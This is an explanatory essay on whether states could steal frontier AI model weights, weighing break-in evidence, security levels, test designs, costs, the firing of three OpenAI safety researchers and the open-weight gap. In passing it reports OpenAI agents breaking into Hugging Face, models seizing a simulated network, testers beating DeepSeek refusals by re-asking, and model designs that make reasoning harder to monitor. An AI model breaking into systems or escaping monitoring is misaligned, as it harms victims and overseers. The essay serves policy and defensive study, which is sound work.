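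Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron told CBS News that a company should assume everyone can hack it and build its systems accordingly, and that many labs weren't doing this well. He estimated that with newer models he could repeat in less than a day what took his team almost three days. Hacktron spent under $3,000 on AI for two months of research on several companies. RAND assumes that a standard state operation has a budget of up to $10 million, over 3,000 times as much, along with 100 specialists and a year to work.

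A state can also try many times. Suppose that getting into a lab's corporate systems is nearly certain and that getting from there to the weights works one time in ten. A single operation then has about a 10% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of ten independent operations succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). States have carried out comparable operations against larger companies. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems in a wide-ranging attack on US government networks.

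### The case that the weights are out of reach

The labs' defenders can cite the same incidents in the labs' favor. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes three of them as breaches of a forum, a television and a sales program, and concludes that nobody got close to a model. Hacktron reached the most valuable code in OpenAI's main repository, but OpenAI says the weights aren't stored there, and the Wall Street Journal's sources agree. Cathedral's researchers spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed.

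Weights are also easier to isolate than anything these intruders reached. Recruiters need salary records and engineers need code, so hundreds or thousands of people must be able to log in to those systems. Very few employees need the weight files. A thief who reached them would have to move a terabyte or more past monitoring designed to detect such a transfer. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights.

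No stolen frontier model has turned up. The labs have attracted hostile attention from governments, criminals and journalists for years, and news of smaller break-ins has come out even when a company tried to keep them quiet. A thief would probably want to use or sell the model, and each additional user might reveal the theft.

### How well the two arguments hold up

Access to salary records doesn't show that an intruder could have reached the weights. In the 65% example, the lesser intrusions support the assumption about the first step but provide almost no evidence about the one-in-ten chance of getting from there to the weights. If that chance were one in a hundred, the combined chance over ten operations would fall from 65% to about 10%. The operations also wouldn't be fully independent, because a lab that notices one attempt can fix the weakness before the next.

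Some evidence about the second step comes from outside the labs. In the British government's Zero Energy test, OpenAI's newest models took over the simulated research network in every completed run, though no security team was monitoring it. This result makes a very low figure hard to defend for a badly monitored lab, but not for a well-monitored one.

The security ratings address weights more directly than the break-ins do, but RAND's levels are untested judgments, and the Financial Times's sources for the rating are anonymous. Anthropic's admission is better evidence because the company knows its defences and has a commercial interest in sounding secure. It also has a legal interest in not promising too much, so the admission isn't a measure of how easily a state could steal the weights.

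The defenders' argument fails in a similar way, because none of the three intrusions on Infobae's list is known to have included an attempt to steal the weights. OpenAI keeps its weights outside the repository, but the code could still help a thief find them.

The lack of a known theft is evidence that none has happened, but its strength depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. Suppose you start with a 30% estimate that some state has already stolen a frontier model. If nine out of ten such thefts became public, the lack of reports should lower your estimate to about 4%. If one in ten did, it should fall only to 28%. These starting figures are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth. A spy agency that copies files without changing them can leave little trace, and it gains nothing by announcing its success. OpenAI kept the much smaller forum breach from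 the public for over a year. Many of RAND's experts said that most high-end state operations they knew of had stayed secret.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running thousands of false accounts to learn from Claude's answers. If they did, they presumably didn't have Claude's weights at the time. That doesn't rule out theft by a Chinese intelligence agency, which might not share a stolen model with private companies for fear that one of them would give it away.

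This evidence makes it more likely than not that a leading state could steal a frontier model if it made the theft a high priority. It is much less clear whether one has already done so. Frontier models may also be becoming more valuable to steal. In the week of the Financial Times report, US officials warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. A government would have a strong reason to want its own copy of a model that could help break the codes protecting banks and military messages.

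### What would settle it

The most direct test of whether a lab's weights could be stolen would be to have a team with a state's resources try to steal a dummy file. The lab could fill the file with random numbers, make it the same size as a real model, and protect it the same way as its weights. The attackers would succeed if they got the file out. The test wouldn't put real weights at risk, and it would avoid the dispute over whether the theft of business records shows that weights could be stolen too.

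A test of whether a state could steal a lab's model weights should run longer than most commercial tests, which last a few weeks, because a state can keep trying for a year. Some attempts should start from outside the lab and others from an ordinary employee's account, since a state might recruit an insider. The lab's security team shouldn't know the dates. The testers would need permission to deceive staff and attack suppliers, within limits that protect the people involved. An independent body could then publish how far each attempt got and how long the lab took to notice, but withhold the technical route until the lab had closed it.

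One successful attempt would show that the weights were reachable, but failures would be harder to interpret. After five independent failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Each new data centre or batch of suppliers would also make old results less useful.

OpenAI's planned tests of its own defences with Cathedral are a step in this direction. Outsiders would learn more from them if OpenAI published whether weights were among the targets and how far the team got. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has called for giving independent evaluators access to developers' internal systems to assess their models and safety measures. If that access included security logs, the evaluators could also check the companies' statements about past incidents.

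Records of real attempts would help too. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and how they defend against such attempts. A lab can report only the attempts it noticed, but even a count of how many reached the restricted systems would be more informative about the weights than any of the break-ins that made the news. Intelligence agencies may know of attempts the labs missed. Rosen wants the government to give the labs classified threat assessments, which could alert a lab to a theft it hadn't detected.

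## What does tighter security cost?

To stop a leading state from stealing its models, a lab would need SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. Reaching it would take years and probably billions of dollars, and would make research slower and more secretive. Published estimates are rough forecasts because no lab is known to have reached SL5.

### Money, time and staff

In the proposal IFP published, Sella Nevo writes that full-scale SL5 facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". He doesn't break the figure down, and any large AI data centre is expensive, so we can't tell how much of the money would pay for extra security. Cost estimates for SL4 are even harder to find.

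Shielded rooms and extra checkpoints could well delay a data centre's opening, which would also cost money. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5% of its value, though the estimate isn't about security. If the loss grows steadily with time, a three-month delay would cost about $125 million.

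Forecasts of how long SL5 would take roughly agree. In 2024, RAND estimated that some of the missing measures would take about five years, or until about 2029. The SL5 Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the task force said the aim was to give US labs the option of SL5 within three years. These forecasts aren't independent, because the task force built on RAND's work.

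People who can design such systems are scarce. Thiergart and colleagues thank contributors including OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, who also have to deal with break-ins at their companies. The standard would also make hiring harder. For staff in the most sensitive jobs, it calls for interviews with their references, close monitoring of their work, and restrictions after they leave. Some good researchers would rather work for a competitor without these requirements.

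### Slower research

Under the standard, the weights stay in isolated areas where only tested and digitally signed code may run. Suppose Dana, the imaginary OpenAI engineer, needs ten versions of a program to get an experiment right. She finishes in under four days if she can try three versions a day, but needs at least ten days if each version must go through a one-day review before she can run it and learn what to change. These numbers are made up. A lab could also shorten the delay by speeding up the reviews or letting her do much of the work outside the isolated area.

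Having to carry data between sites on disks would also disrupt training across several data centres, because the computers normally exchange updates continually. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of a form of training that exchanges updates once a day.

They expect isolation to make more commercial sense once AI can do most AI research, because a lab would then earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. Until then, a lab that disconnects its best model from the internet can't sell customers access to it.

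Pressure to release models quickly has already conflicted with caution at OpenAI. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats, which cites New York Times reporting that two employees warned executives the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The warning came months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

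### Waiting for suppliers

A lab can't reach SL5 quickly, however much it spends, because some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even if an intruder controls the rest of the server or attacks the chip physically. Chip makers take years to develop such features, so labs have to ask for them while the chips are still being planned. A lab could do without one of the missing features by allowing only combinations of operations that it has checked for leaks, but that would mean extra work for its engineers.

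*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a US national AI project would require, warns that components from existing suppliers could contain hidden Chinese surveillance or sabotage tools. Factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips, and moving production to the United States would take years. A lab that waited for American parts would fall behind competitors that didn't wait.

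### Secrecy and the three dismissed researchers

Strict secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a lab's models are safe. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers. The facts are in dispute, but the case shows how secrecy and outside safety checks can conflict.

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang argued that companies should keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. New designs that let a model do more of its thinking internally could make monitoring harder. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used such a technique. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak.

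According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, of passing information to the press. The investigators found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted chat app. OpenAI fired all three about a week later. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information.

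| | What the researchers say | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared | All three broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once |
| Korbak | Talking to the evaluator METR was his job, and OpenAI told him he had communicated through unapproved channels | Staff weren't approved to use Signal, but that wasn't the only reason for the dismissals |
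| Wang | OpenAI told her the reason was access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove and had used by mistake | It had no problem with the access itself |

METR had hired Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had named Korbak to the team working with METR. That supports Korbak's claim that these conversations were part of his job. But OpenAI could have authorised the conversations and still forbidden him to hold them on a private phone. Disappearing messages are a common precaution in Silicon Valley, as Korbak says, but they remove evidence that might have cleared him.

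The researchers believe the stated reasons were a pretext. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI's research leaders denied this in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, writing that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed that models should remain possible to monitor.

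All three had spoken openly about AI's dangers for weeks. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI had therefore tolerated some public criticism, but it fired him about three weeks later. A company can also punish a real breach more harshly when the person responsible is a critic. To judge whether OpenAI did so, we would need to know how it has treated other employees who used Signal for work.

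By late October OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details. OpenAI may have good reason not to publish the details, since they could reveal what it wants to protect. But it could explain itself privately to the people it fired, and all three say they never received a written explanation. The House Democrats asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence.

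The dismissals may discourage other staff, whatever OpenAI's motive. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, quotes Wang warning that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next". She and her colleagues have an interest in presenting the case this way, but employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it.

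Part of the conflict is hard to avoid because a model's design is valuable to thieves and can also affect how well people can monitor the model. In October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its employees', but told employees not to share model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings from a pilot of its own. A lab could let a few vetted evaluators study the design on its own computers, where it can log what they copy. Korbak also wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would help honest employees and make real leaks easier to recognise.

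### If a free model is four months behind, why steal one?

One argument against tighter security is that a stolen model soon loses its advantage, because open-weight models, which anyone can legally download, catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in Epoch's overall capability score was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

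Later estimates for particular skills are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the British government's estimate.

| Published | What the test covered | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (Epoch AI) | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 (Epoch AI) | General capability | 4 months |
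| July 2026 (AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show that the gap is growing. AISI compared its result with its own earlier tests and found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, one of the models AISI tested, "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap if hosting companies run the open models badly.

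Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a free model matches it in July. A thief who copies the weights in January is six months ahead of people who use free models. Copying them on release day gives a four-month lead, and copying them in June gives a one-month lead. If the lab never releases the model, the lead could last longer, partly because other developers can't train their own models on its answers.

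A thief who can remove a model's safeguards has a large advantage over a paying customer, but a small one over someone with an open model. In AISI's tests, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. A run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The older closed model Claude Opus 4.5 got further, at $85 a run, but many criminals will find the open model good enough.

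A gap of a few months may still matter a great deal in hacking, and AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix flaws before criminals have anything similar without safeguards. Someone who steals a model early can use it while many of those flaws have not been fixed.

Attackers can exploit such an opening quickly. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and each attack required only one click from the victim. The result also supports the other side of the argument, because GLM-5.3 is free and attackers don't need to steal it. But a stronger stolen model might find flaws that nobody has started to fix.

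A short lead could be more dangerous in biology than in hacking. A vaccine against a new disease usually takes much longer to produce than a software fix, which a company can release within days. A group that learns to make a weapon also keeps that knowledge after free models catch up. None of the estimates in the table covers biology, and AISI cautions against applying its hacking result to other skills.

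The lead might also grow. Thiergart and colleagues are most concerned about labs whose models can nearly automate AI research. A state that stole such a model and had enough chips could use it to build better ones, so it might still be ahead when free models matched the stolen one. The argument from the four-month gap is therefore much weaker for unreleased models and for states than for ordinary released models and criminals with modest aims.

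### How much security, and who should pay?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie their security plans to what their models can do. The best argument for this is that a lab shouldn't accept heavy restrictions to protect a model that would be of little use to a thief. Nevo adds that companies and governments can develop the tools for SL5 now without using them yet, and that doing so need not slow AI progress. The SL5 Task Force takes the same approach.

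The weakness of this approach is that each lab decides how much security is enough. The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues helps companies work out what protection a particular method would need, but leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits. A company will tend to spend too little if a theft would mostly harm other people. Nicholas Leiserson, a policy expert at the Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News that the labs alone are deciding how much risk society accepts.

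Nevo doesn't expect the market to solve the problem, because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind if its competitors don't. He wants the US government to fund research on secure chips, help screen staff and have its own hackers attack important AI systems every quarter. The government would first build small pilot sites that only run finished models. Later it would own full-scale SL5 data centres, which public-private partnerships would operate like the country's national laboratories. IFP has separately proposed a security partnership between government and industry, alongside faster permits and financing for data centres.

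Governments can do things that companies can't, such as using classified intelligence to vet staff. Thiergart and colleagues say labs may need that help to reach SL5. But a government that owned data centres would have more control over the technology, and could classify information that outside evaluators now see. Public money would also benefit some of the world's most valuable companies, so taxpayers could reasonably ask for security requirements or a share of the returns.

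Others want to slow development until protection catches up. Wang coined the term "pacing" for this, according to the letter she wrote with Balesni and Korbak. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI later endorsed the idea. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. These supporters mostly worry about losing control of AI, but the best argument for slowing down also applies to theft. A company can postpone a training run within a day, but it can't build a shielded data centre or design a new chip that quickly.

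The labs' lead over open models limits how long they can pause without losing it. If open-weight developers kept their current pace, they could catch up with the paused labs in about four months, or somewhat longer if they depend on learning from the labs' newest models. A longer pause would need to include open-weight developers, and therefore China, where many of the best open models come from.

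There is a strong case for starting the slow preparations now under any of these proposals. Designing secure chips and buildings costs money but barely interrupts research, and a lab that waits until its models are dangerous will have to either run them for years without adequate protection or stop using them. Deciding when to turn on the strictest controls is harder, and at present the labs mostly make that decision themselves.
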